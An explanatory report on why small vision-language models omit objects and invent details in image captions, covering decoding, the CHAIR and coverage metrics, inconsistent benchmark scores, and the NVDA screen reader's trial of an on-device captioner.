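# Object fixation and hallucinated detail in image captions from small open-source vision-language models

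## How an image captioning model works and what can go wrong

Image captioning is the automatic description of a picture in ordinary language. Its best-known use is alternative text, which a screen reader reads aloud to a blind person in place of an image. *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025), a post about the captioning model in the Firefox browser, reports that nearly half the images on the web still have no alternative text. The Firefox model runs on the user's own computer, so private pictures can stay there. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. In this report, a small model has up to about 10 billion parameters, and some working captioners have fewer than 200 million.

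Small captioning models make two characteristic errors. They name a few prominent objects and leave out the rest of the scene, and they mention objects or details that the picture does not contain. An invented photograph of a kitchen can illustrate both. A woman sits at a table with an open laptop. Beside the laptop are a blue mug and a bowl of oranges. A second chair is empty, and a grey cat is asleep under the table. Behind the woman are a refrigerator, a window with a potted plant on the sill, and a wall clock. The photograph contains twelve kinds of object: woman, table, chair, laptop, mug, bowl, orange, cat, refrigerator, window, plant, and clock.

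### From pixels to probabilities

Most current models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a text decoder. The encoder is usually a Vision Transformer (ViT). It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers called a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through layers of attention, where each vector takes in information from all the others, in amounts that depend on learned weights. At 512 × 512 pixels, the kitchen image becomes a grid of 32 × 32 patches, which gives 1,024 vectors. *SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the encoder in its smaller models. The cat is a pattern spread over a few dozen of these vectors, none of which is labelled "cat", and the clock, if it is small, is spread over perhaps four.

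The connector converts these vectors to the format that the decoder takes as input, and it can also reduce their number. SmolVLM merges neighbouring vectors before the conversion, and its smaller versions did best when each 4 × 4 block became one vector. That leaves 64 vectors for the whole kitchen, each covering a square of 64 × 64 pixels, so the clock may share a vector with the wall around it. Marafioti and colleagues note that heavy merging hurts performance on tasks that need precise location, such as reading text. Larger photographs go in as several tiles plus a shrunken copy of the whole.

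The text decoder writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It commonly takes in the image in one of two ways. *GIT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) and SmolVLM join the image vectors and text vectors into one sequence. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead adds cross-attention layers to the decoder, through which each token draws on the image vectors. In both designs, each new token can depend on the whole image and all the text so far.

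What comes out of the decoder at each step is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, writes the probability of a whole caption as the product of those steps:

$$p(\text{caption} \mid v) = p(t_1 \mid v) \times p(t_2 \mid t_1, v) \times \cdots \times p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}, v)$$

Here *v* stands for the image vectors and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the tokens of the caption. Suppose the decoder has produced "A woman sitting at a table with a". It might give "laptop" a probability of 0.5, "mug" 0.1 and "phone" 0.05 (the numbers are made up). There is no phone in the kitchen, but sentences that begin this way often mention one, and the probability depends on the words so far as well as the image. Wang and colleagues point out that GIT without its image input is a language model. The predictions such a model makes from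 words alone are called the language prior, and this prior still affects the caption when the image is included.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make human-written captions more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each training image is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the human caption. The loss does not compare the caption with a list of what is in the picture. Giving probability to a false object raises the loss only by taking probability away from the word that the human writer used, and omitting an object does not raise the loss if the human writer omitted it too.

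During training, the model predicts each word from the earlier words of a human caption, but in use it relies on its own earlier words, so a wrong word becomes part of the context for everything after it. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) narrowed this gap in *Show and Tell*, an early neural captioning system, by gradually feeding the model its own words during training. This raised its score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, by up to 1.5 points.

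### Choosing the words

A decoding method turns the token probabilities into a sentence. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. For example, after "A woman" the decoder might give "sitting" a probability of 0.5 and "working" 0.4. The most probable next token might then be "at" (0.4) after "sitting" and "on" (0.7) after "working". Greedy decoding would produce "sitting at", with a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, even though "working on" is more probable at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

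At every step, beam search extends the best *k* partial captions and keeps the best *k* of the results. Greedy decoding is beam search with *k* = 1, and *k* = 2 would have found "working on". A wider beam generally gets closer to the most probable caption, but that caption may not be the best one. Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20, then tried more sizes and found that a beam of 3 scored best. The model reproduced captions from the training data 80% of the time with the wider beam, compared with 60% with the narrower one. They concluded that the model had either overfitted or learned an objective that does not match human judgement.

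When Li and colleagues used BLIP to write captions for web images, they found that beam search tends to produce "safe captions that are common in the dataset". They preferred nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, here those that together make up 90% of the probability. This gave more varied captions, but BLIP's own filter rejected 25% of them as not matching the image, compared with 19% for beam search. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that a beam of five produced fewer false objects than narrower beams in every captioner they had trained with the ordinary loss, though not always in those trained to maximise a caption score. Those were older recurrent models, so the result may not apply to every current one.

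Decoding settings also affect length. Each further token multiplies the caption's probability by a number below one, so raw probability favours short captions. By default, GIT uses a beam of four with a length adjustment to offset this. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the sample code for ViT-GPT2, a widely available captioner, stops every caption at 16 tokens. A normal sentence of that length could not name all twelve kinds of object in the kitchen.

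### Two families of model

Dedicated captioners take an image and return a caption, with no request from the user. They learn from image-text pairs. GIT is among the simplest, with an image encoder pretrained to match images with texts, a linear layer, and a text decoder that started from random weights. It comes in sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 billion parameters, and the largest learned from 0.8 billion image-text pairs. BLIP has 252 million parameters in its pre-training form. Mozilla's *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly* (2024) describes the Firefox model as a ViT with a shrunken version of the language model GPT-2, totaling 182 million parameters. Firefox still used the model in December 2025, while its developers worked on its accuracy.

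Most of the image-text pairs come from the web, where the text next to a picture often does not describe it. Li and colleagues show one image whose web text was "from bridge near my house"; BLIP captioned it "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". Developers therefore usually add a second stage, in which they fine-tune the model on captions that people wrote to describe the images.

The standard source of captioned images is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs. Its 2014 release has 82,783 images for training, 40,504 for validation and 40,775 for testing, with at least five human captions for each. COCO also separately outlines and labels the objects in the pictures, using 80 categories such as person, cat and dining table, so researchers can compare what a caption mentions with what is there. Rohrbach and colleagues found that people often do not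 mention everything in the scene, so a model that imitated these captions perfectly would also leave things out.

The second family, instruction-following models, uses a language model already trained on large amounts of text as its decoder. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises it, the image vectors pass through a small network, and the language model then takes them as input like any other token vectors. Finally, instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recast every training example as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens.

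With a request *q* in the context, the *i*-th factor of the formula becomes *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *v*). The right caption for the kitchen therefore depends on the request. Some omissions that are harmless when the request is "Describe this image in one sentence" are failures when it is "List everything you can see."

SmolVLM comes in three sizes, with 256 million, 500 million and 2.2 billion parameters. The smallest consists mostly of an image encoder with 93 million parameters and a language model with 135 million. SmolVLM's training data includes captioning as well as questions about images, documents, charts and tables. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an older model on which researchers still test methods against hallucination. According to *VIB-Probe* (2026), it uses a two-layer network to connect an encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, to the 7-billion-parameter language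 model Vicuna.

Newer small models keep the same layout. Huang and colleagues built ArgusVLM in sizes from 256 million to 2 billion parameters, and *VisionPangu* (2026) presents a 1.7-billion-parameter model that includes a 1-billion-parameter language model. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of reading text in images, includes one group of open models with about 2–3 billion parameters and another with 7–9 billion. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are among the families it covers.

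The two families overlap. GIT, for example, can answer questions after fine-tuning, with the question placed at the start of the text. In practice, the families differ in how much language the decoder had learned before it was trained on images, and in how many kinds of request its training included.

### What counts as an error

Here are five captions that a model might produce for the kitchen.

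| Caption | Compared with the photograph | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A woman sitting at a table with a laptop. | All true; nine of the twelve kinds of object are missing | Omission |
| A woman sitting at a table with a laptop and a phone. | There is no phone | False object |
| A woman at a table with a laptop and a red mug. | The mug is blue | Wrong attribute |
| A cat sleeping on a table next to a laptop. | The cat is under the table | Wrong relation |
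| A woman with a laptop at a table with three chairs. | There are two chairs | Wrong count |

The first caption shows object fixation, which means that it mentions only a few prominent or familiar objects. Its coverage, the share of the objects in the image that it mentions, is three out of twelve. "Object fixation" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. In vision research, a fixation is a place where the eyes come to rest. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses the word in that sense for a captioning model that also predicts where a viewer will look next.

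The phone is a hallucinated object because the caption mentions it but the image does not contain it. Hallucinated detail is a broader term for any stated content that the image does not support, including the phone, the red mug, the cat on the table and the third chair. Researchers classify these errors in different ways. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that detect caption errors, has seven types: object, attribute, number, text, relation, location and direction. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups wrong colours, counts and relations as "semantic drift", where the caption names the right object but gets facts about it wrong.

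Misnaming an object can count as more than one type of error. If a caption calls the cat a dog, *HalDec-Bench* counts an object hallucination. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) counts a recognition error and reserves "hallucination" for objects that are not a misreading of something else in the scene. Under this report's definitions, the dog is a hallucinated object and the cat is an omission.

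An omission, such as the cat under the table, can also have more than one cause, and the caption alone does not show which. When a recent model left an object out of its description, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* asked the model about that object directly. If the model still failed to detect it, the study recorded a detection error. If the model recognised it, the error was in choosing what to mention.

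An omission is not always a fault. Rohrbach and colleagues describe captions as summaries, and readers don't expect a summary to mention every object in the image. "A woman sitting at a table with a laptop" is a good caption for a photo album, even if it leaves out the clock on the wall. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a study of video captions, sensibly had its annotators mark an omission only when a central event or necessary information was missing, and ignore optional background. Annotators still have to judge what is central, which depends on who is reading the caption and why. The laptop caption, for example, would not help someone who wants to know whether the cat is in the kitchen.

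The phone is an error whether the caption is for a photo album or for a person looking for the cat, and a blind reader cannot discover the mistake from the text. People can disagree about whether an object is present, but those disagreements are about labels. For example, COCO's annotators outlined dining tables, while people say "table" for coffee tables as well. Rohrbach and colleagues, who introduced CHAIR, a standard measure of false objects, cite a video-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than about specific detail. They also cite a study of visually impaired people, some of whom preferred captions that cover more, while others preferred captions that are right.

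## Counting absent and missing objects with CHAIR

Comparing two captioning models requires counting their errors over hundreds or thousands of images. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) counts hallucinated objects by matching a caption's words against a list of what the image contains. It dates from 2018, and papers on new models still report it. A companion formula, coverage, counts the objects the caption leaves out.

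### The procedure

CHAIR, as Rohrbach and colleagues defined it, works on COCO images and COCO's 80 object categories. Each caption goes through four steps:

1. Split the caption into words.
2. Reduce each word to its singular, so that "cats" becomes "cat".
3. Look up each word in a list of synonyms and replace it with a COCO category. "Player", for example, becomes *person*. Words that match no category drop out. A two-word name such as "hot dog" counts as one object, so the program does not also find a dog.
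4. Compare the remaining categories with those known to be in the image. Any category that is not among them is a hallucinated object.

A category counts as present in the image if it appears in COCO's object labels or in the human captions for that image. The human captions also go through the first three steps.

CHAIR needs both the COCO labels and the human captions because each can miss objects that are in the image. The synonym list maps "table" to *dining table*, the only kind of table that COCO labels, so with the labels alone, a model that writes "table" for a coffee table would be marked wrong. With the captions included, the word is accepted if one of the human writers also used it. The human writers, in turn, may not mention a clock on the wall that the labels include. When Rohrbach and colleagues tried each source alone, the hallucination rates rose because some objects that were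 present were counted as hallucinated.

Even with the sources combined, CHAIR still counts a coffee table as hallucinated if no human writer mentioned it. In the 2018 study, dining tables were the most frequently hallucinated object for all but one of the models, and some of those may have been real tables of another kind.

Two scores come out of the comparison, one for object mentions (*i*, for instance) and one for captions (*s*, for sentence):

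$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one false mention}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower is better for both. Neither score changes when a caption omits something, so coverage needs its own formula:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories in the image that the caption mentions}}{\text{categories in the image}}$$

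### A short caption and a long one

Of the twelve kinds of object in the invented kitchen photograph, only the window has no COCO category, so coverage here is out of eleven. Suppose one model writes, "A woman sitting at a table with a laptop." Another writes, "A woman sits at a table with a laptop, a phone and a red cup. A bowl of oranges is next to the laptop. Behind her are a refrigerator, a clock and a window with curtains, and a spoon lies on the table."

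| | Short caption | Long caption |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions | woman, table, laptop | woman, table, laptop, phone, cup, bowl, oranges, laptop, refrigerator, clock, spoon, table |
| False mentions | none | phone, spoon |
| CHAIR_i | 0/3 = 0% | 2/12 = 17% |
| At least one false mention? | no | yes |
| Coverage | 3/11 = 27% | 8/11 = 73% |

The laptop and the table each appear twice in the long caption. CHAIR_i counts every mention, so repeating an object that is in the image lowers the score slightly. Coverage counts each category once. Across the two captions, CHAIR_s is 1/2 (50%). CHAIR_i is 2/15 (13%) because it pools the mentions from both captions before dividing.

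The short caption gets a perfect CHAIR score even though it leaves out eight of the eleven objects, because CHAIR does not measure omissions. For this reason, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) also report coverage, which they call recall, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*. They used the same prompt to ask two instruction-following models for detailed descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. SmolVLM2, with 2.2 billion parameters, mentioned a hallucinated object in 20.1% of its captions, compared with 48.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But SmolVLM2 also covered fewer of the objects, 70.2% compared with 81.3%, although the two models' captions had nearly the same average length.

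### Why similarity to human captions is not enough

CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), from 2015, is the best known of the automatic caption scores that predate CHAIR. It measures how closely a caption resembles the human ones. It counts the sequences of one to four words in each caption and gives less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset. It then compares the model's list of weighted counts with the list for each human caption, using cosine similarity, which is high when two lists have their large values in the same places, and averages the results. Papers scale the score differently, and many report it multiplied by 100.

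CIDEr does not check whether a word is true of the image. An invented object lowers the score slightly by adding a few word sequences that the human captions lack, but the rest of the sentence can raise it by more. Rohrbach and colleagues show a photograph of a woman on the phone, with no bench in it. One captioning model produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*", and another produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The first caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr and the second 0.54. CHAIR_i is 1/3 for the first caption, since the bench is one of three object mentions, and 0 for the second.

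The same study also compared the scores across whole test sets, since a single photograph could be a fluke. For three captioners, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of hallucinated objects was between 0.19 and 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, correlated somewhat better, at 0.22 to 0.32, but it still gave the caption with the bench a higher score.

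Models still hallucinated objects as they improved. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, tested several captioners trained on millions of image-text pairs. The large version of OFA scored 140.5 on CIDEr (multiplied by 100) and the base version of BLIP scored 133.3, but each mentioned a hallucinated object in 8.9% of its COCO captions. Training a model directly to raise its CIDEr score often makes it hallucinate more.

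CIDEr captures information that CHAIR lacks, such as whether the caption describes the right activity. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate captions from five models for 500 images, from 1 to 5. CIDEr correlated with these ratings at 0.28. Adding 1 − CHAIR_s to it raised the correlation to 0.32, so even the combined score is a weak guide to what people prefer.

### What CHAIR leaves out

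The long kitchen caption contains four false details, and CHAIR counts two of them. "Curtains" matches no COCO category, so CHAIR discards it at the third step. The caption also calls the blue cup red, but CHAIR checks only objects, not their colours. It also misses wrong counts and relations. For example, "A cat sleeping on a table" would get a perfect score, even though the cat is under the table.

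These gaps can make an improvement look larger than it is. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, tested a method called VHR, which strengthens the parts of a model's attention that respond most to the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VHR cut CHAIR_s from 48.6% to 34.5%. They also ran a test called CapMAS, in which GPT-4o, a large commercial model, splits a caption into single statements, which can be about colours, numbers and positions as well as objects, and checks each one against the image. The share of true statements hardly changed, from 62.8% to 62.5%, and the score for how much of the image the caption covered fell from 33.3 to 25.8. The comparison with CHAIR_s is not exact, because CapMAS used different images and merged five captions into one.

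CHAIR also makes mistakes within its 80 categories because it matches strings and ignores context. In a photograph with no fruit, for example, it counts "an orange scarf" as a hallucinated orange. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR wrongly flagged "orange" so often that they removed the word from their main results. In the kitchen, which does contain oranges, "an orange scarf" would instead count as a correct mention of the fruit and raise coverage. CHAIR would also count "there is no dog in the room" as mentioning a dog.

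### Longer lists and open vocabularies

The simplest fix is to give CHAIR a longer list of objects. NoCaps is a set of images chosen to test captioners on objects that COCO does not cover, with labels from 600 classes. Dai and colleagues merged these classes into 139 broader categories and ran CHAIR on them. They kept a class if it had subclasses, or if it had no class above or below it. They merged classes because a model that writes "dog" should not be marked wrong when the human caption has "puppy".

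On the NoCaps images furthest from COCO, the base version of BLIP mentioned a hallucinated object in 10.5% of captions, compared with 8.9% on COCO. For VinVL, an older captioner, the rate rose from 10.0% to 21.2%. Dai and colleagues attribute the rise to unfamiliar images, and that probably explains most of VinVL's increase. But the list of object categories also changed, from 80 to 139, and the longer list can catch false objects that the shorter one would miss.

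AMBER is a separate benchmark, with 1,004 images and its own labels. As Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, describe it, annotators listed the visible objects in each image and also objects that would be plausible there but are absent. A phone would be a good candidate for the second list in the kitchen. AMBER reports four scores for captions:

- CHAIR, the share of recognised object mentions that are false (the equivalent of CHAIR_i).
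- Cover, the share of the listed visible objects that the caption mentions.
- Hal, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object (the equivalent of CHAIR_s).
- Cog, which tracks mentions of the plausible but absent objects.

AMBER thus measures both omission and invention, and it needs no language model as a judge. Its coverage score does not always agree with coverage on COCO. In tests by Mañas and colleagues, SmolVLM2 covered fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO but more on AMBER, 58.4% to 49.3%. The reason isn't clear, though the COCO images are more crowded. An object detector found an average of 21.4 objects in them and 9.9 in AMBER's. Which model appears to omit more can therefore depend on the list of objects used to score the captions.

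Open-vocabulary measures drop the fixed list. ALOHa, from 2024, uses a language model to list every object that the caption presents as visible. Xie and colleagues instructed the model to keep adjectives, skip things that cannot be seen (such as sounds), and mark an object as "possibly" there if the caption's wording is uncertain. ALOHa then uses numerical representations of the words to compare each object with the reference objects by meaning. "Curtains" would now count, and a language model should easily distinguish an orange scarf from the fruit. ALOHa produces a similarity score, where higher is better, and this score cannot be read as a percentage of false objects.

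OpenCHAIR keeps the logic of CHAIR_i but is not limited to its 80 object categories. A language model writes captions that mention a wide range of objects, and an image generator turns them into synthetic images. To score a captioner, a language model judges whether each object in the new caption is in the original one. This method provides variety with little effort, but the image generator can add things that the original caption does not mention or leave out things that it does.

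In both measures, software does part of the human annotators' work, and its errors affect the score. To estimate coverage without labels, for example, Mañas and colleagues used an object detector that can look for any named object. On COCO images, 63% of its detections were correct, and it found 56% of the objects present. CHAIR's word matching is crude, but its mistakes are easy to trace, which may be why CHAIR is still used.

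### One model, three scores

Three papers from 2026 report CHAIR_s for unmodified models from the Qwen2.5-VL family, using greedy decoding. Xie and colleagues report 24.6%, Hu and colleagues report 27.4%, and *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.4%.

| | Xie and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
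|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | not given |
| Prompt | "Please describe this image in detail." | the same | not given |
| Token limit | 512 (main experiments) | 128 | 512 |
| COCO images | three random sets of 500 | one random set of 500 | 500 |
| Average caption length | 144 | not given | not given |
| CHAIR_i | 7.1% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| CHAIR_s | 24.6% | 27.4% | 47.4% |

The gap between the first two scores could be due to chance. If the true rate is 25%, a sample of 500 images has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the observed difference is 2.8. The token limit does not seem to explain the gap. Longer captions tend to contain more errors, so a limit of 128 tokens should have made the score of Hu and colleagues lower than the other, but it is higher.

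Chance cannot explain a gap of 20 points. The scoring doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the papers report similar scores for an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Xie and colleagues report 48.6%, and both Hu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues report 51.0%. Yin and colleagues must have run Qwen2.5-VL differently. Their using a smaller version of the model seems unlikely to explain the gap, because Hu and colleagues also tested the version with 3 billion parameters, and it scored 23.6%, lower than the larger one.

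The most likely explanation is that the captions were much longer. The share of object mentions that are false (CHAIR_i) is only 1.4 times as high as in Xie and colleagues' test, while the share of captions with a false mention (CHAIR_s) is 1.9 times as high. More mentions per caption would produce that pattern. Xie and colleagues report similar figures for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a CHAIR_i of 9.8%, a CHAIR_s of 51.6% and an average caption length of 317. A different prompt could have led Qwen2.5-VL to write longer captions, but this remains a guess without the prompt or the caption lengths.

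AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5 also vary between papers. Mañas and colleagues report hallucinated objects in 31.8% of captions, Hu and colleagues in 33.2%, and Yin and colleagues in 47.7%.

Before anyone compares two CHAIR scores, several things have to match:

- **The model**, including its size and version.
- **The prompt.** When Mañas and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the qualities they wanted in a caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 48.9% to 44.0%. A change of the same sort took Llama-3.2-Vision, a larger model with 11 billion parameters, from 20.5% to 25.2%, as its average caption grew from 92 to 160.
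- **The decoding method and token limit.** In the same study, a beam search of width 30 raised LLaVA's score from 48.9% to 55.0%.
- **The images.** With separate random samples of 500, a difference of less than about five points may be chance. Running both models on the same images removes much of this noise.
- **The category list and the reference labels**, since a longer list can catch more errors and a missing source of labels creates false ones.

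Papers should report average caption length and coverage alongside the score, so that readers can tell a more accurate model from one that mentions fewer objects. Comparisons between papers often don't meet these conditions, though comparisons within a single paper usually meet most of them. The captions that Rohrbach and colleagues scored in 2018 averaged about nine words, whereas an instruction-following model can now write a caption of a paragraph or more. BLIP's 8.9% is a rate per sentence and Qwen2.5-VL's 24.6% is a rate per long description, so readers cannot tell from these numbers which model is more likely to invent an object each time it names one.

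## Why captions keep to a few prominent and familiar objects

"A woman sitting at a table with a laptop" mentions three of the twelve kinds of object in the invented kitchen photograph. A captioner can produce it even if its encoder has registered everything in the room. Many people would write much the same thing if asked for a one-line description, because they name what stands out and then stop. Models learn this habit from human captions, and the usual decoding methods strengthen it.

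### What people mention first

The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that when grammar leaves word order free, speakers order their words by how much weight they give each concept. Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017) tested a related idea in *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models*, asking whether people mention eye-catching objects first in captions and whether models trained on human captions do the same.

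The researchers combined three datasets that covered the same 1,000 photographs. The first had 50 human-written sentences for each photograph, and the second had hand-drawn outlines of everything in it, in 222 categories. The third recorded people's eye fixations as they looked at the photographs freely, without describing them. The researchers measured how strongly an object drew attention by its share of all the fixations on an image. They then had four captioning models, all trained on COCO, describe the same photographs, including Show and Tell, an early system from Google.

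In sentences from both people and models, objects named early had drawn more fixations, on average, than those named later. Objects named second and third were also larger than those named after them. Some categories, such as *person*, did not always follow the pattern.

| Who wrote the caption | Share of objects present that the caption mentions | Share of looked-at objects that it mentions | Match with gaze (AUC) |
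|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.2% | 30.2% | 0.681 |
| Microsoft's model | 20.6% | 30.3% | 0.671 |
| Aalto University's model | 20.4% | 29.5% | 0.670 |
| Show and Tell | 19.5% | 29.2% | 0.664 |
| Neural Talk | 18.7% | 29.3% | 0.666 |

In a typical sentence, people mentioned about a fifth of the categories present. This share is low partly because the long list of categories does not separate background from foreground, and few people would mention that a kitchen has a floor. People named more objects in fuller scenes, except when a scene was overcrowded.

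People were more likely to mention an object if viewers had looked at it, but they did not always do so. Viewers had looked at 60.2% of the objects that people mentioned. By Bayes' rule, this figure and the two in the table imply that viewers had looked at about 42% of all the objects present (0.602 × 0.212 / 0.302). People therefore mentioned about 15% of the objects that viewers had not looked at, half the rate for objects they had. These estimates are approximate, since the same calculation with the models' captions puts the share of objects looked at between 34% and 41%, although the eye movements were the same.

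For the last column of the table, Tavakoli and colleagues tested the order of mention by turning each caption into a map of the image, with more weight on objects named earlier, and checking how well the map predicted fixations. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a place where nobody did. Guessing would score 0.5. Even the human captions scored only 0.681, so gaze explains a modest part of what people write. The models' captions scored within 0.02 of the human ones.

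Tavakoli and colleagues also conclude that better captioning models agree more closely with human attention. The evidence is thin because it comes from only four models, and Show and Tell has a higher CIDEr score than Neural Talk but a slightly lower AUC.

Captions can leave out objects that attract the eye. Bird cages were one example, perhaps because people wrote about the bird instead. A writer may also use a general word that implies an object, as "a woman in a kitchen" implies a refrigerator. Writers also judge which details matter. Mozilla shows a COCO photograph of a birthday cake whose human caption describes the candles as long but omits the cherries on the cake and the office around it.

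### From human captions to a model's choice of words

If the people who wrote the training captions left out a cat under the table, the training loss doesn't reward a model for mentioning it. The model can learn to give the cat some probability if a few captions include it, but decoding can still leave it out of every caption the model generates.

Suppose that 100 people describe photographs like the one of the kitchen, and all of them begin "A woman sitting at a table with a". Sixty continue with "laptop", 15 with "mug", 15 with "bowl" and 10 with "cat" (the numbers are invented). Let *q*(*w*) be the share of writers who chose the word *w*, and *p*(*w*) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss at this step is

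$$-\sum_w q(w)\,\log p(w)$$

The training loss is lowest when the model's word probabilities match the frequencies in the training captions, so training pushes the probability of "cat" towards 0.10. Sampling words in those proportions would mention the cat in one caption out of ten. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, here "laptop", so no caption mentions the cat.

Greedy decoding also picks the most likely option when deciding whether to end a caption. If seven in ten of the people who wrote "laptop" stopped there, greedy decoding always stops there and omits the objects that the other three went on to name. Beam search can choose differently at a given step, but it also favors probable captions.

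Captions favour familiar names in the same way. The plant on the windowsill might be a geranium, and a few caption writers might recognise it, but most would write "plant", so greedy decoding would choose that word. The probabilities also depend on how often objects appear in the training captions, alone and together, which helps to explain why captions mention objects that aren't in the image as well as why they omit some that are.

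People's choices about what to mention seem to account for most of the omission in one-sentence captions, with training and decoding adding little. In the study by Tavakoli and colleagues, the best of four models mentioned about 0.5 percentage points fewer of the objects than people did, and the worst 2.4 points fewer. Those gaps also include any objects that the encoder failed to register. The evidence is indirect because a model can match people's rate of mention while choosing different objects, and because the models had learned from COCO's captions rather than the sentences in the comparison. All four models are also older designs, but current dedicated captioners still learn from short COCO captions with the same kind of loss, so the pattern probably carries over, though the exact numbers may not.

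A second experiment in the same study supports the idea that models learn the selection from captions. Tavakoli and colleagues built a captioner and gave extra weight to the parts of the image that a separate program predicted people would look at. They tried two such programs, and neither made a real difference on COCO, the dataset used to train the captioner. CIDEr was 0.837 without the extra weight and 0.836 or 0.841 with it. On the 1,000 photographs from outside COCO, the score rose from 0.585 to about 0.615. They suggest that the captioner had already learned COCO so well that the extra weight could not improve it much there. The higher CIDEr score means that the captions came closer to what people wrote, not necessarily that they covered more of the scene.

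### The captioner in the NVDA screen reader

All of this concerns the kind of photographs that people caption for datasets, but screen reader users encounter many other images. NV Access, which develops the free Windows screen reader NVDA, tried to build a small captioner into it. Users could already install add-ons that send an image to a large model online. NVDA's *Support image descriptions using local AI model*, a developer's note on the new code, lists the drawbacks of relying on the internet, including privacy, cost, delay, and many users' poor connections and old computers. The developers picked the ViT-GPT2 captioner to balance accuracy, speed and low use of resources.

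Christensen (2025) announced the feature on October 3, 2025, in *NVDA 64-bit with on-device image description alpha build now available*. It was in a test version of NVDA 2026.1, needed a download of about 230 MB and described images only in English. It was off by default and, according to a message in the thread *NVDA and accuracy on the web*, ran only when the user asked for a description.

Testers posted their results under the announcement the same day. One tried an image received through WhatsApp, and the captioner returned "A man looking at his cellphone". Be My AI, an online service, described the same image as a screenshot of a Facebook feed whose main post warned drivers about people throwing rocks from a bridge. For another tester, the captioner described the computer's desktop as an advertisement for a Korean fashion show. Given a web page, it described a blue water bottle. A few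 days later, a third tester complained that the descriptions were only a few words long and suggested a way to ask for more detail.

The first of these captions contains both errors that small captioners typically make. Judging by Be My AI's description, the man is a hallucinated object, and the caption omits the warning to drivers, which is the reason anyone would share the image. The model's design makes such errors likely. According to Mozilla, which started from the same model for Firefox, its encoder is a ViT that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and its developer fine-tuned the model on COCO. A phone screen might be 2,400 pixels high. Reducing that height to 224 pixels shrinks letters 40 pixels tall to fewer than 4, so the text of the post is probably unreadable by the time the image reaches the encoder.

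The decoder has learned from captions of everyday photographs, in which a phone usually appears with a person holding it. A dedicated captioner also has to produce a caption for every image. Even if the image doesn't closely resemble any of its training photographs, the most probable caption is still a common one, so the captioner describes a stock scene. This explanation fits the three examples, though nobody traced what happened inside the model.

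Users could not have followed the suggestion to ask for more detail, because this captioner doesn't accept requests. A developer replied that NV Access would like to let people ask follow-up questions, but only after solving the feature's other problems. Forcing the decoder to produce longer captions would have added words, but they might not have described the image.

In about December 2025, NVDA's developers put "Could be" in front of every AI image description and added a warning not to rely on the feature in high-stakes situations. *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, the note on that change, says the captioner tends to hallucinate, "especially when used on material other than photographs". The prefix told listeners to be careful, but it was the same for good and bad descriptions, so it could not help listeners tell them apart. The note also says that the change does not address the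 underlying problem.

On January 28, 2026, a developer confirmed that the feature would not be in the 2026.1 release because the descriptions were not good enough and turning it on caused significant lag (*Inquiry about on-device AI image description feature in 2026.1 Alpha*, 2026). Early in 2026, the developers also tried the Firefox captioner, which a contributor swapped in on a separate experimental branch in tianzeshi-study's *replace the default model with Mozilla's distilvit*.

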